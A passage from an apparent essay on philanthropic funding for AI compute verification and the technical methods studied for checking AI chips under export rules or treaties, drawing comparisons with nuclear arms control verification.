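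RAND's president, Jason Matheny, could spend the money as he chose. He had worked in the White House and at IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, and Open Philanthropy said his record there had impressed it. The Levinson Foundation had placed similar trust in von Hippel, but Matheny had about 150 times as much to spend, even after adjusting for inflation. He put some of the money into RAND's graduate school, which awards doctorates and lets RAND train its own successors, as few think tanks can. The Survival and Flourishing Fund later gave RAND's technology and security centre another $1 million, according to Longterm Wiki's *General support of Technology and Security Policy Center*, an entry in a public database of grants.

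The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) is a smaller think tank whose work includes compute governance and international agreements. Longterm Wiki's *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy — General Support (2025)* records $11.5 million of core support from Open Philanthropy over two years. Coefficient says it sets a higher standard for core support than for project grants because a whole organisation is harder to assess than a single project.

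Epoch AI measures how fast AI is advancing and publishes the data, much as the Nuclear Information Project does for warheads. Longterm Wiki's *Epoch AI — General Support (2025)* lists a grant of $4.1 million over two years. In 2026 Coefficient renewed its support with $68 million over three years, which it says is more than double what it gave Epoch in the previous four years. Epoch plans to roughly triple its capacity and start new work on the economics of AI. Under the new grant, Epoch will receive each year about 250 times what the Ploughshares Fund gave the Nuclear Information Project in 2019, though that project had other funders and a much narrower scope.

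| Grant | Amount | Length | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy to IAPS, 2025 | $11.5 million | 2 years | $5.8 million |
| Open Philanthropy to Epoch AI, 2025 | $4.1 million | 2 years | $2.1 million |
| Coefficient to Epoch AI, 2026 | $68 million | 3 years | $22.7 million |
| MacArthur to Princeton's nuclear program, 2018 | $2.8 million | 6 years | $0.5 million |
| Carnegie to Princeton's nuclear program, December 2025 | $0.8 million | 2 years | $0.4 million |

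All five grants are core support. The AI grants are much larger, but MacArthur's lasted longer, which matters to people deciding whether to leave a secure job. Epoch's yearly income from this grant is nearly half of the $47 million a year that Toma estimated for all nuclear security philanthropy in 2022.

### University groups and single projects

Universities receive a smaller share of AI governance money than of arms control money. Ford and MacArthur paid mainly for university centres, whereas the biggest AI governance grants went to independent institutes. MacArthur's 2003 initiative also persuaded universities to promise permanent posts, which none of the AI grants is known to have done. Open Philanthropy did give the Massachusetts Institute of Technology $3.6 million in January 2025 for research on AI trends and their effects, according to Longterm Wiki's *Massachusetts Institute of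 Technology — AI Trends and Impacts Research (2025)* (2026). That was six times what the nuclear consortium gave the same university a year later to study whether inspectors could detect warheads on satellites.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative is based at a university. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), its report on how countries could check one another's AI projects, concluded that they could verify compliance with rules for data centres within a few years with a serious effort. They would have to install special equipment and build a data centre that both sides trusted. IAPS says its research manager, Renan Araujo, and a consultant, Onni Aarne, contributed to the report. Much of this work comes from a small circle of people who move between institutes, as was also true of nuclear arms control.

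The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a policy organisation, has a grant of the more restricted kind. *IST Launching AI Chip Export Control Initiative with Support from Open Philanthropy* describes a project to find out why companies and officials fail to stop banned chip exports and to design better enforcement. The subject is narrow, and the obvious client is the US government, which already has export controls and wants them to work. An analyst who decided halfway through that export controls were a mistake would have trouble changing the project's direction under this grant.

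Coefficient usually prefers to start with grants of $200,000 to $2 million a year for one or two years, and to consider a larger grant once it has seen results. It suggests that applicants who need less than $200,000 a year try other funders first. The Princeton group's funders also started small, but von Hippel's first grant would fall below Coefficient's usual minimum even after adjusting for inflation.

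### Longview's call for ways to check AI chips

In 2025 Longview offered between $2 million and $10 million for research on hardware-enabled mechanisms, which are features of a chip, its firmware or attached equipment that help to verify or limit how someone uses the chip. Longview Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals on Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms (HEMs)* set out five kinds of work that it wanted to support:

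- designs and prototypes, such as a way for a chip to prove roughly where it is
- tamper-resistant enclosures that owners could fit to existing chips
- attacks on security features, to find their weaknesses
- a new organisation to build flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEGs, which are secure processors that could enforce many different rules on a chip
- workshops and conferences

Longview made it easy to apply. Researchers first sent up to 300 words about themselves and their idea, which Longview said should take less than an hour. It aimed to reply within a month and to decide within three months of receiving a full proposal. It offered to help promising applicants write that proposal, and to introduce applicants to possible partners. Companies could also apply, without giving up shares in return. The deadline was 6 June.

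The technical conditions were stricter. Proposals had to apply to leading Nvidia chips already in use and potentially work in data centres with tens or hundreds of thousands of them. Longview wanted mechanisms that could be in place within one to five years, and preferred software updates and add-on equipment to new chip designs. The mechanisms were aimed mainly at cheats who feared being caught. Longview thought ordinary companies would need less elaborate checks, and that no device would stop a hostile state that did not care about detection. It also asked researchers to protect users' privacy and, where possible, publish their designs.

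Applicants had to explain how their research would get into a real chip, since Nvidia and its rivals would probably manufacture the final product. They could build something a chipmaker might buy, show that an idea worked, answer a technical question or write the software rules for using a mechanism. The Princeton physicists had no such requirement, but their Arak paper similarly showed the Iran negotiators in detail that a design would work.

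The budget was small for these aims. Longview suggested that the FlexHEG organisation alone might need $2 million to $10 million to produce a working device in two or three years, the same range as the budget for the entire call. Funding it fully could therefore have left nothing for the other four kinds of work. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) suggests cheaper first steps, such as adapting open-source designs for security chips, or checking whether processors already inside AI chips could do the job after a software update.

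In 2024, before Longview did, the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Application Announcement* invited proposals for FlexHEGs, for use in checking international agreements. Longview's AI programme officer, Aidan O'Gara, knew the subject well and co-wrote *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025). MacArthur's Ruth Adams could likewise judge proposals for herself. But a programme officer who has argued for an idea in print may find it harder to notice that it isn't working.

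The call's results are hard to judge because Longview has not announced the winners on the call's web page. Longview says that it "helped catalyze" the field in 2025. Its main fund for AI supported 18 organisations between December 2024 and September 2025, according to Longview Philanthropy's *Frontier AI Fund*, but Longview shows the fund's report only to people who might give more than $100,000. It says privacy lets it support riskier or confidential projects. That is a fair reason for privacy when a grant funds a search for flaws in chip security, but a much weaker one when it funds a workshop. MacArthur lists its grants publicly and published a summary of the critical 2007 review of its science initiative, so outsiders can see what it funded and judge how well the grants worked.

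After making a grant, Longview Philanthropy meets regularly with the recipients and asks whether the grant has made the world better, and how. This sounds more demanding than the annual report that von Hippel sent to all his funders, but outsiders don't see the answers.

Longview may have helped fund a workshop in May 2026, as *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) displays its logo beside the hosts'. Two AI safety organisations, FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety, brought together more than 100 researchers and engineers there to discuss how outsiders could check AI systems without full access to them.

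### The companies that build prototypes

Amodo Design, a hardware engineering firm, is building a pilot system to check what AI chips have been calculating. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* says the pilot uses a rack of Nvidia H200 chips, with taps that copy the network traffic so that a checker can repeat some of the calculations. The firm also works on wiping a computer's memory and measuring its power use. This work is close to what Longview asked for, but Amodo doesn't say who pays for the pilot.

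Lucid Computing, a start-up, runs a test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat verification equipment attached to racks of Nvidia H100 chips. The attackers choose the test methods and publish the results, including failures. This suits a company that hopes to sell its technology, because customers have little reason to trust a test the seller controls. A similar arrangement could have helped the Pentagon in 2000, when General Kadish said he could not explain how missile defence would beat decoys.

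The Princeton group needed little equipment for most of its work, and when NRDC needed seismometers, it turned to Scripps, which already had some. AI verification projects need people who can build and test electronics, so firms may be better hosts than universities or traditional think tanks. But firms have customers to satisfy, and they rarely train people who will later criticise their products.

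Philanthropists have to pay for some of this work before any government asks for it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute spent most of its history on mathematical research into AI safety, and its governance team now studies what a treaty to restrict AI development would require. The team's paper *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that fitting existing chips with a secure processor and a tamper-proof enclosure would take one to three years, and that making new chips with stronger security and replacing the old ones would take two to five. If governments started the engineering only after agreeing on a treaty, they would have no way to enforce it for years.

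In the nuclear case, governments did most of the expensive work. Amodo cites Project Vela, the American programme to detect nuclear tests, and the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988. It also reports that on 28 July 2026 leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government to support tools for slowing or pacing AI development. If the government agrees, foundations could play the same role as in Kazakhstan, where they paid for the first stations before the Air Force took over the funding.

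### The nuclear groups and AI

The Federation of American Scientists and the Princeton program both now do some work on AI, but neither appears to work on compute verification. The federation hosts AI fellows and publishes policy proposals such as *The FAIR in Education Act*, which is about AI in schools. It is unclear who pays for the federation's AI work.

Carnegie's 2025 project grant to the Princeton group covers AI only as one of several possible threats to nuclear forces. The group has long studied such threats, and Carnegie is a nuclear funder rather than an AI one. The group's experience with zero-knowledge inspection of warheads could still help people who want to check AI chips.

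Some funders support both fields. Longview began 2026 with six grantmakers for AI and four for nuclear weapons, and Founders Pledge also gives to both.

### Short of money, or of people?

The claim that verification lacks money and people comes partly from those who want more of both. In *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, verification researcher Naci Cankaya calls the field "still tiny and bottlenecked by talent and funding". He was reporting on a workshop of about 40 people in Berkeley, initiated by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk. He was also openly recruiting data-centre network engineers, cryptographers, chip security specialists and people who build hardware for high-speed trading, as well as diplomats and veterans of arms control.

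A campaigner for an AI treaty between the United States and China makes nearly the opposite complaint. In *Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI*, a funding appeal on the donation website Manifund, he argues that nearly all AI safety money goes to alignment, interpretability (the study of how models work inside) and compute governance, leaving little for diplomacy. His group has raised only $70,000, so he too has a financial interest in the claim. He also groups compute governance with alignment and interpretability, which are much larger fields. Compute governance includes export controls and other policy work, so verification engineering could be short of money even if he is right.

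The known sums fit Cankaya's view better than the campaigner's. Longview's call, even at its upper limit of $10 million, is less than 3 per cent of what Coefficient committed to AI safety in 2025. Some of the money for RAND, IAPS and others must also go to verification, but probably not enough to change this conclusion.

Coefficient Giving calls talent "the bottleneck to progress" in *Project Tailwind*, its search for founders of new AI safety organisations. It also says that a shortage of its own staff is the main thing keeping it from doing more. When it closed its governance call in January, it explained that it wanted staff to spend more time looking for gaps themselves. A researcher whom the staff don't know may therefore struggle to get funding even while Coefficient is looking for ways to spend money.

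One researcher, for example, sought funding for a postdoctoral project at a Paris laboratory on proving how much computing an AI developer used without revealing anything else. Manifund's *Postdoc work on building affordable zero-knowledge protocols* lists about $60,000 from Coefficient, given for the applicant's career change rather than for this project. A review on the site by the AI model Claude Opus 5.5 described the project as valuable but expressed doubt that such proofs would ever be efficient enough for the largest AI systems. The Princeton group began in a similar position.

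Coefficient Giving is trying to attract experienced people with money that nuclear programmes never had. Its *Navigators Incubator* funds security experts for six months to two years while they plan a new project, and lists compute verification among the problems that need a leader. Coefficient aims to match their current salaries up to a limit, and hopes they will then propose projects worth $10 million or more. Princeton, by comparison, offers its nuclear postdocs at most $72,000 a year. The Navigators' funding is still soft money, however, because they have no guarantee of support afterwards.

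Good pay can bring a chip engineer into the field within months, but it takes longer for that engineer to learn what inspectors need and what a government would accept. Twelve days after first speaking with the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, Coefficient approved $10 million for the institute he founded to interest mathematicians in AI safety. The foundations that backed the seismologists in 1986 moved about as quickly, but the seismologists already knew how to do the work.

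Much more money may be coming. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reported in September that about $40 billion a year in new giving depended on two AI companies going public. Anthropic has since gone public. It has pledged 5 per cent of its shares to charity, and its seven founders say they will give away 80 per cent of theirs, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. Charities of every kind hope to receive some of this money, and AI verification would get only part of it. The donors' wealth also depends on the companies that verification might restrict.

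That wealth could also shrink quickly. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that Moskovitz and Tallinn are also heavily invested in AI, so a crash would hit the field's old and new donors together. One person he consulted thought there was at least a 10 per cent chance that the leading AI companies would lose about 80 per cent of their value within two years. The Nuclear Threat Initiative faced the same problem when its AOL Time Warner shares fell after 2000.

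## What compute-verification specialists do

Compute-verification specialists design and test ways to check compliance with an export rule or a treaty on AI when neither side trusts the other. An inspector needs to know whether the chips are where they should be and whether they are running only what the rule or treaty allows.

Compute-verification specialists concentrate on chips because the other ingredients of AI are easy to copy. A trained model is a file of numbers, called weights, and anyone who copies the file has the model. Algorithms spread through papers and people who change jobs. A chip has a serial number, can be in only one place at a time and uses a lot of electricity. *Verification for International AI Governance*, the Oxford report, adds that specialised chips do AI work much better than other hardware, although the most powerful gaming processors come close.

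Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the second question into two tasks that together require more than one method. An inspector must confirm that the work an operator declares happened as described and broke no rule. The inspector must also rule out undeclared work, whether in known data centres or hidden ones.

### Finding the chips

The cheapest way to locate a chip is to time its replies. A server at a known place sends the chip a message, and the chip signs its answer with a secret key that no other chip has. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond, and the message has to go there and back, so

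d ≤ 100 · t

where *d* is the distance in kilometres and *t* is the time for the round trip in milliseconds. If the answer arrives after 5 ms, the signal spent at most 2.5 ms travelling each way, and the chip must be within 500 km of the server.

A circle of that size around Singapore includes parts of Malaysia and Indonesia but none of mainland China. Around Hanoi it would include some of southern China, so a server there would have to require a faster reply. The chip is usually closer to the server than the edge of the circle, because cables do not run straight and the chip needs time to sign its answer. Every millisecond it spends on signing adds 100 km to the radius. Longview Philanthropy asked researchers for an accuracy of 100 to 500 km, which is enough to identify the country in most cases without revealing the building.

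A fast reply shows that a chip is near the server, but a slow one may only mean that the network is busy. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) warn that determined smugglers could also manipulate the timing or take over one of the servers. They suggest registering each chip at a particular site and placing many servers near countries where smuggling is likely. The method does not work on chips in a crate or a warehouse, and it does not show what a chip is calculating.

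It is the most mature of the new methods. Engineers have built a basic version for Nvidia's H100 chips, although it assumed that the server's main processor could be trusted. Nvidia has confirmed that it is developing its own version, which will reportedly appear first on its newer Blackwell chips. Avellar and Grunewald put the cost at under $1 million for the chip's built-in software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers. In 2025 *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimated that the method would take two to four years. Avellar and Grunewald now say it could be in place in about a year.

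Physical inspection is older and more intrusive. Inspectors visit a data centre, compare serial numbers with export records and check a random sample of machines. They also need to switch the machines on, because a matching label doesn't prove that a machine is genuine. In 2026 US prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The men allegedly put out non-working copies of servers, with manufacturers' labels and serial-number stickers, in place of machines that had already gone to China. One allegedly posed as an assistant from the site's local law firm during the inspection.

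Video inspections cost less, but an operator could use AI to fake the footage. Inspectors can make that harder with unexpected requests, such as asking staff to hold up a code or open a particular rack. The IAEA already uses cameras in tamper-evident containers to monitor nuclear material. It learned the limits of visiting declared sites when its early inspections failed to detect Iraq's secret weapons programme.

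An inspector could instead ask for the chips. In a scheme that Avellar and Grunewald describe, the US government would pick serial numbers at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby embassy or trade office. If a share *p* of the chips is missing and the inspector asks for *k* of them, the chance of discovering this is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If a large buyer had diverted 5 per cent of its chips, 60 requests for randomly chosen chips would give a 95 per cent chance of detecting the diversion. Data centre staff already replace faulty chips. In a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing centre, they replaced about 0.45 per cent a year. The paperwork is harder, because the government has no central register of who owns which chip.

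*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) compares 24 of the nuclear agency's tools with possible AI equivalents and comes to a similar conclusion. Krawec thinks a complete hardware inventory for each data centre is a sound idea but not feasible soon, because no international body can compel companies to provide one. She thinks a public database of news, patents, shipping records and company announcements would be much easier, since researchers could build it without anyone's permission.

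### Limits on what a chip can do

Some proposals would restrict chips as well as locate them. A chip could require a digitally signed licence and slow down after a set number of operations unless the owner renewed the licence. If the issuer also checked the chip's location, it could refuse to renew the licence of a smuggled chip, which would then lose much of its value. The licence would not show what the chip had been doing. Whoever held the signing key could also slow down every chip that depended on it, so Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any such action. When Longview called for research in 2025, designs had been published, but Longview was still looking for prototypes that would work on current Nvidia chips.

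Another approach limits the connections between chips. Training a large model normally takes thousands of chips that exchange results at high speed. Engineers could allow each chip to communicate quickly only with a fixed group of others, so that nobody could combine many small groups into a large training cluster. This would not affect small-scale work, but it would fail if developers learned to train large models over slow connections, which the Oxford report assumes they will.

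Limits on outgoing data also protect models from theft. A thief could copy 500 gigabytes of model weights in a little over an hour at one gigabit per second, but would need 46 days at one megabit per second. Such a limit is simple to set in software but difficult to enforce against an insider or a foreign intelligence service. Longview proposed competitions in which one team would build a limiter and another would try to break it.

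### Measuring electricity

Some specialists study power measurements because an inspector can own the meter and doesn't have to trust the operator's software. For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 chip and made 930 five-second recordings while the chip ran 17 AI models and 25 other tasks. They used a classifier to identify whether the chip was training a model, running a finished one (inference) or doing something unrelated to AI. The classifier was right 97 per cent of the time on models that were not in its training data.

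Training stands out because it includes a step, updating the model's weights, that depends mainly on memory and draws less power than the rest. Gargiulo and Kulp tried four ways of disguising this step and made another 680 recordings. The disguises reduced training speed by 28 to 69 per cent. An improved classifier, tested each time on a disguise it had not been trained on, still caught three of the four at least 99 per cent of the time. It caught the fourth, which hid small updates among ordinary inference, only 48 to 88 per cent of the time. Adding a rule to detect the brief drop in power raised that to at least 98 per cent.

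They tested only one chip, and an inspector could hardly attach a probe to each of 100,000. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026), Kimpson, Baker and Graham asked whether one meter for a whole building would be enough. During training, all the chips calculate together and then pause to exchange results, about once a second, so the building's power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm, which drifts as chips overheat or slow down. To track the rhythm, the researchers borrowed a method from sonar and the search for gravitational waves.

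In simulations, the method detected at least 96 per cent of training runs within five minutes, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. The meter needs to take only two readings a second. A 1 per cent rate is too high for a treaty, because an honest operator would set off about three false alarms over the 288 five-minute periods in a day. Combining a whole day's readings reduced false alarms to one run in a thousand.

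They also tried eight ways to hide the rhythm. Only varying the amount of work in each cycle by extreme amounts succeeded. This hid training in up to 73 per cent of five-minute periods, but over a day the meter still detected at least 87 per cent of such runs. In small experiments, the irregular training also needed roughly two to nearly four times as much computation to reach the same result. A cheat could accept the extra computation, but one in a race would lose much of the advantage. However, the power data were all synthetic, and any other job with a similar rhythm would also set off the alarm, so the method needs a trial in a working data centre.

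Meters are much worse at measuring how much computation took place. The energy that a chip uses per operation depends on its voltage, the numbers it is multiplying and how precisely it stores them. An operator can therefore do the declared work efficiently, let the inspector assume that it was done inefficiently, and spend the difference on hidden work. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, worked out the largest amount that could escape notice, as a share of what the machine could do if it ran the declared type of work all the time:

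β = the smaller of h·(r₂ − r₁)/c + E/(c·M) and γ·(1 − h)

Here *h* is the share of capacity the declared work uses, and *r₁* and *r₂* are the lowest and highest energy it might need per operation. Hidden work needs at least *c* per operation, *E* is the uncertainty about energy for cooling and idling, and *M* is the number of operations the machine can do in the period. The hidden work also has to fit into the machine's spare time, but it can run γ times as fast as the declared work if it uses a less precise number format. For example, if the declared work uses half the machine's capacity and γ is 2, the machine has room for *M* hidden operations.

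On Nvidia's A100 chips, the worst case for β was 1.16, so a power meter alone could not rule out hidden work exceeding the machine's entire declared capacity. This assumes that every uncertainty favours the cheat, but the researchers also found a schedule that used no more energy than honest work and still reached a β of 0.41. In a data centre with 10,000 chips, that would equal the full-time output of 4,100. If the inspector could repeat the declared work at the same voltage and clock speed, and the operator were subject to several other restrictions, the limit fell to 0.059, or 590 chips. Power meters are therefore useful mainly alongside some way of checking the declared work.

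### Recording the work and repeating it

The most detailed records would come from the chips themselves. Many AI chips can already confirm which software they started with and process data that the machine's owner cannot read. With further development, a chip could sign a log of what it had run. Baker and colleagues think this would leave the smallest margin for error, but everyone would have to trust the companies that designed and made the chip. Ordinary power and temperature readings cannot replace such a log, because the operator's software reports them and could replay readings recorded during permitted work.

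In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) designed a gateway to record the traffic on every cable that connects a data centre to the outside world. The gateway calculates a hash of each piece of data, a short code that changes if anyone alters the data. The inspector keeps the hashes and the operator keeps the data. The inspector can later pick some hashes and demand the data behind them. The operator cannot substitute more innocent data because the hashes would not match.

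The inspector can check a random sample of records instead of all of them. By the formula for missing chips, 3,200 checks would have a 96 per cent chance of revealing that an operator had misreported one record in a thousand. The number of checks needed does not depend on the amount of traffic, which makes the idea practical for a data centre that handles billions of messages.

The gateway is also designed so that neither side has to trust a processor the other supplied. A simple optical splitter lets the operator see everything sent to the inspector and confirm that only hashes leave the building. The two sides jointly generate any random numbers the gateway needs. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. Their published design is untested, and it works only if nobody can run another cable into the building.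 It should stop the results of forbidden work from leaving the data centre, but it would not stop the work itself.

The inspector repeats some of the recorded work to check whether it is what the operator claims. *DiFR* (2025) describes how to do this for answers from a language model. The operator states which model, settings and random numbers it used, and the inspector runs that model over the same question and answer. The results rarely match exactly, because chips round numbers in slightly different ways. The inspector therefore tests whether the differences are small enough to come from rounding, or large enough to suggest another model or a cheaper version of the same one.

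*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a similar method that works for training. The company divides the work into blocks and records a hash at the boundaries of each. A checker can then rerun any block without rerunning the earlier ones, and can check many blocks at once. Amodo is using the DiFR method in its pilot, which should clarify the practical difficulties.

Repeating declared work does not reveal undeclared work. To detect that, an inspector would have to compare the total declared computation with the data centre's capacity or power use, and this comparison is subject to the uncertainty that Kimpson and colleagues measured. The operator will not hand over its model, and the inspector will not trust the operator's machines, so most plans include a small data centre for repeating the work, which both sides build and guard together. Participants in the Berkeley workshop that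 Cankaya reported on thought that moving secret data there safely was one of the main unsolved problems.

### Two plans for a complete system

The Oxford report combines these methods in a way that its researchers intend to survive bad luck. They make four pessimistic assumptions:

- Developers will be able to train large models across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency.
- Algorithms may improve so fast that a given number of chips can do far more.
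- Armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work.
- Treaties may have to cover even that work.

Compute-verification specialists propose that each data centre should produce hashes of its computations, using either the security features already in some AI chips or new devices on its network. The operator would later send the encrypted data to a neutral data centre, where machines would confirm that the data matched the hashes and test whether the work had followed the rules. The inspector would learn the result without seeing the data, and could keep some of the tests secret so that the operator could not prepare for them. A country could use both methods at once, so that a flaw in the chips would not disable the network devices.

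The Oxford report estimates that governments could design and install devices outside the chip in perhaps as little as several months of concentrated work. New features inside chips would take several years, because manufacturers would have to design them and then replace enough of the older chips. These estimates are judgements, not engineering schedules, and the shortest looks optimistic compared with the one to three years that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute allowed for adding secure processors to existing chips. Adding those processors is harder than attaching a simple network device, but the devices needed to make the scheme work at scale do not exist yet.

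The report also separates agreements that countries could verify now from those they could not. A joint research project is easy to verify because its members can see what happens to the money and chips they contribute. Rules on what data centres compute cannot be verified today but could be after five years of serious effort. Detailed rules for AI in weapons would remain very hard to verify because armies do not want inspectors examining their drones.

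Baker and colleagues take a different approach and look for several methods that could each work alone. They interviewed 18 experts and considered only projects that use thousands of advanced chips for months, which leaves out most companies and nearly all university research. They arrived at six "layers" of verification:

| Layer | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | The most detail about what a chip did | Both sides must trust the supplier, and old chips may need replacing |
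| Taps on the network between chips | Can be added to existing chips | The strongest versions need redesigned equipment |
| Power meters and other sensors, plus repeated work | Can be added to existing chips | Needs a trusted data centre and unsolved research |
| Whistleblower programmes | Simple, and ready to use | Fails if the few people who know stay loyal |
| Interviews with staff | Simple, with precedents | Fails if staff lie well |
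| Intelligence agencies | A country can act alone | Hard for other countries to confirm |

With several layers of verification, a cheat has to defeat all of them. If three methods each had an even chance of catching a violation, and failed independently, the cheat would escape one time in eight. But methods can fail together. An operator who controlled access to the building could interfere with both the network taps and the power meters, so layers that depend on people are a better safeguard than another sensor.

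Baker and colleagues do not estimate how many years the technical layers would take. They expect that cheats could get round these layers until research makes substantial progress, but that whistleblower programmes and interviews would need relatively little preparation. Their agreement with the Oxford report is weaker evidence than agreement between separate teams would be, because Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, worked on both. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute also contributed to the Oxford report.

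These systems can deter cheating without being impossible to defeat. A government that expects to gain a little from cheating, and to lose a lot if caught, may decide against it even with a fair chance of success.

### Chip location becomes a political issue

Location checks have gone furthest in Washington, where the aim is to stop smuggling rather than to verify a treaty. In May 2025 eight House members from both parties introduced the Chip Security Act, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). Tom Cotton, a Republican, had already introduced a version in the Senate. One of the House sponsors, Bill Foster, a Democrat and former particle physicist who has designed chips, had told Reuters that much of the tracking technology was already in Nvidia's chips. He also wanted to prevent unlicensed chips from starting.

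*The Architecture of AI Leadership*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a draft of the bill that excluded consumer hardware, did not require "kill switches" and left some measures, such as slowing chips down, for later study. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill unanimously in March 2026. If it becomes law, the Commerce Department would have up to a year to require a security mechanism on exported AI chips.

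For that mechanism, the department could choose among several options besides a location check by signal delay, including periodic audits at the buyer's site. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that an operator who knows when the auditors are coming can move the evidence first. She says she has no legal training, but her point is good, and nuclear inspectors learned it long ago. She also thinks a year is too slow for such a fast-moving technology.

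Chipmakers have given conflicting accounts of whether chip tracking is feasible. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". In November, Foster said that Nvidia's technical staff had told him privately that the company could do it. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which summarises an interview in *MIT Technology Review*, adds that the staff never put this in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, quotes Nvidia as calling software location checks "technically feasible to develop".

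The industry reasonably worries about installing untested security software on very expensive machines. But trade associations also want proof that the method works at global scale before the law takes effect, and nobody can provide that without using it at that scale. A trial on one type of chip in a few countries would be better evidence than either side's assurances.

Support for the bill crosses party lines. Dorsey (2026) argued for it at the conservative Heritage Foundation in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*. In November 2026 it was one of three chip-security bills that senators were considering adding to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. Negotiators expected to publish the final text in December.

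Under existing export rules, foreign data centres with a special authorisation to receive American chips must keep inventory logs and report twice a year. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that enforces the rules, has little money and old technology. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes smuggling routes through so many companies and countries that the bureau has found it almost impossible to stop them. The Trump administration has requested $450 million for the bureau in 2027, which Avellar and Grunewald say would not be enough. They propose letting accredited private auditors do much of the checking.

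Discussion between the United States and China is much less advanced. The two governments have said they will keep AI out of the control of nuclear weapons, but they did not agree on a way to check. Vice-President JD Vance said he did not know whether the United States could pause dangerous AI development, because China might carry on. Ding Xuexiang, a Chinese vice-premier, warned in January 2025 about disorderly competition in AI. Both remarks suggest a use for verification, but Cankaya reports that the Berkeley participants found essentially no community in mainland China working on it for treaties. The lack of one also matters for the engineering, since new chip features might need cooperation from Huawei as well as Nvidia.

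Amodo has suggested claims that the two countries might want to prove to each other. One is that a group of chips is only running finished models, not training new ones. Another is that a company's internal research uses a model that has passed certain tests. Engineers need governments to say which claims matter most, because a tool for checking one may be useless for another.

### Privacy, hidden functions, old chips and better algorithms

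Companies fear, with reason, that inspectors would learn their secrets. Security researchers have used power and magnetic signals to work out the structure of AI models, and some have reconstructed users' text from traces of a model's activity. The best protection is to collect less data. A location check can report only the country, and the gateway sends the inspector only hashes. Gargiulo and Kulp found that their classifier worked almost as well with 256 times fewer readings, so an inspector could use a slower probe that picks up less. Nobody has yet shown how slow the probe must be to keep a model's design safe.

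A mechanism that reports on a chip could also contain a hidden function that spies on its owner or shuts the chip down. The owner cannot rule this out by inspection, because checking the whole structure of an advanced chip would destroy it. The draft American bill would require the Commerce Secretary to make sure mechanisms do not add weaknesses that attackers can exploit. That might satisfy an American company, but a Chinese buyer has little reason to trust the Secretary's assurance. For a treaty, the Oxford researchers would use simpler devices outside the chip, which both sides could make together in an older type of factory and then inspect. This is a convincing solution for network taps and power meters, but it does not help with location software that Nvidia writes and installs itself.

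Older chips present a different problem because some of the powerful chips already in use around the world may lack the security that a check requires. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says that H100 chips appear to prevent owners from going back to older built-in software, but considers the protection too weak to rely on. Inspectors could attach meters and taps to old machines, and old chips matter less each year as faster ones replace them. Neither point helps with chips that a government hid before signing, for which other countries would depend on sales records, intelligence and whistleblowers.

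More efficient algorithms could make any limit on computation out of date. If the computation needed to train a given model halved every year, a limit set today would in three years allow a model that now needs eight times that limit. Governments could lower the limit each year, but they would then have to inspect smaller and smaller data centres. The Oxford researchers accept that small sites will need inspection. Their scheme can check a model's code, data and test results as well as the amount of computation, so a treaty could set rules for what a model is able to do. Governments would then need tests that reliably measure dangerous abilities, and developing those tests is a separate, unsolved problem.

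The line between training a model and using it is also becoming less clear, because developers now improve results by giving finished models more computation for each problem and by adapting them after training. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that most proposed mechanisms are designed to detect training, which may become harder to distinguish from use. A power meter that reliably detects training would be much less useful under a treaty if the most dangerous work no longer involved training.

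## How far the nuclear record applies to AI

Most researchers who look to arms control for lessons about AI have studied treaties rather than the scientists who influenced them. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) examines five international arrangements, covering nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and arms exports, and concludes that an AI agreement would probably need strong verification. Its best evidence is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no formal inspections. The Soviet Union breached it by building a secret biological weapons programme, which defectors revealed.

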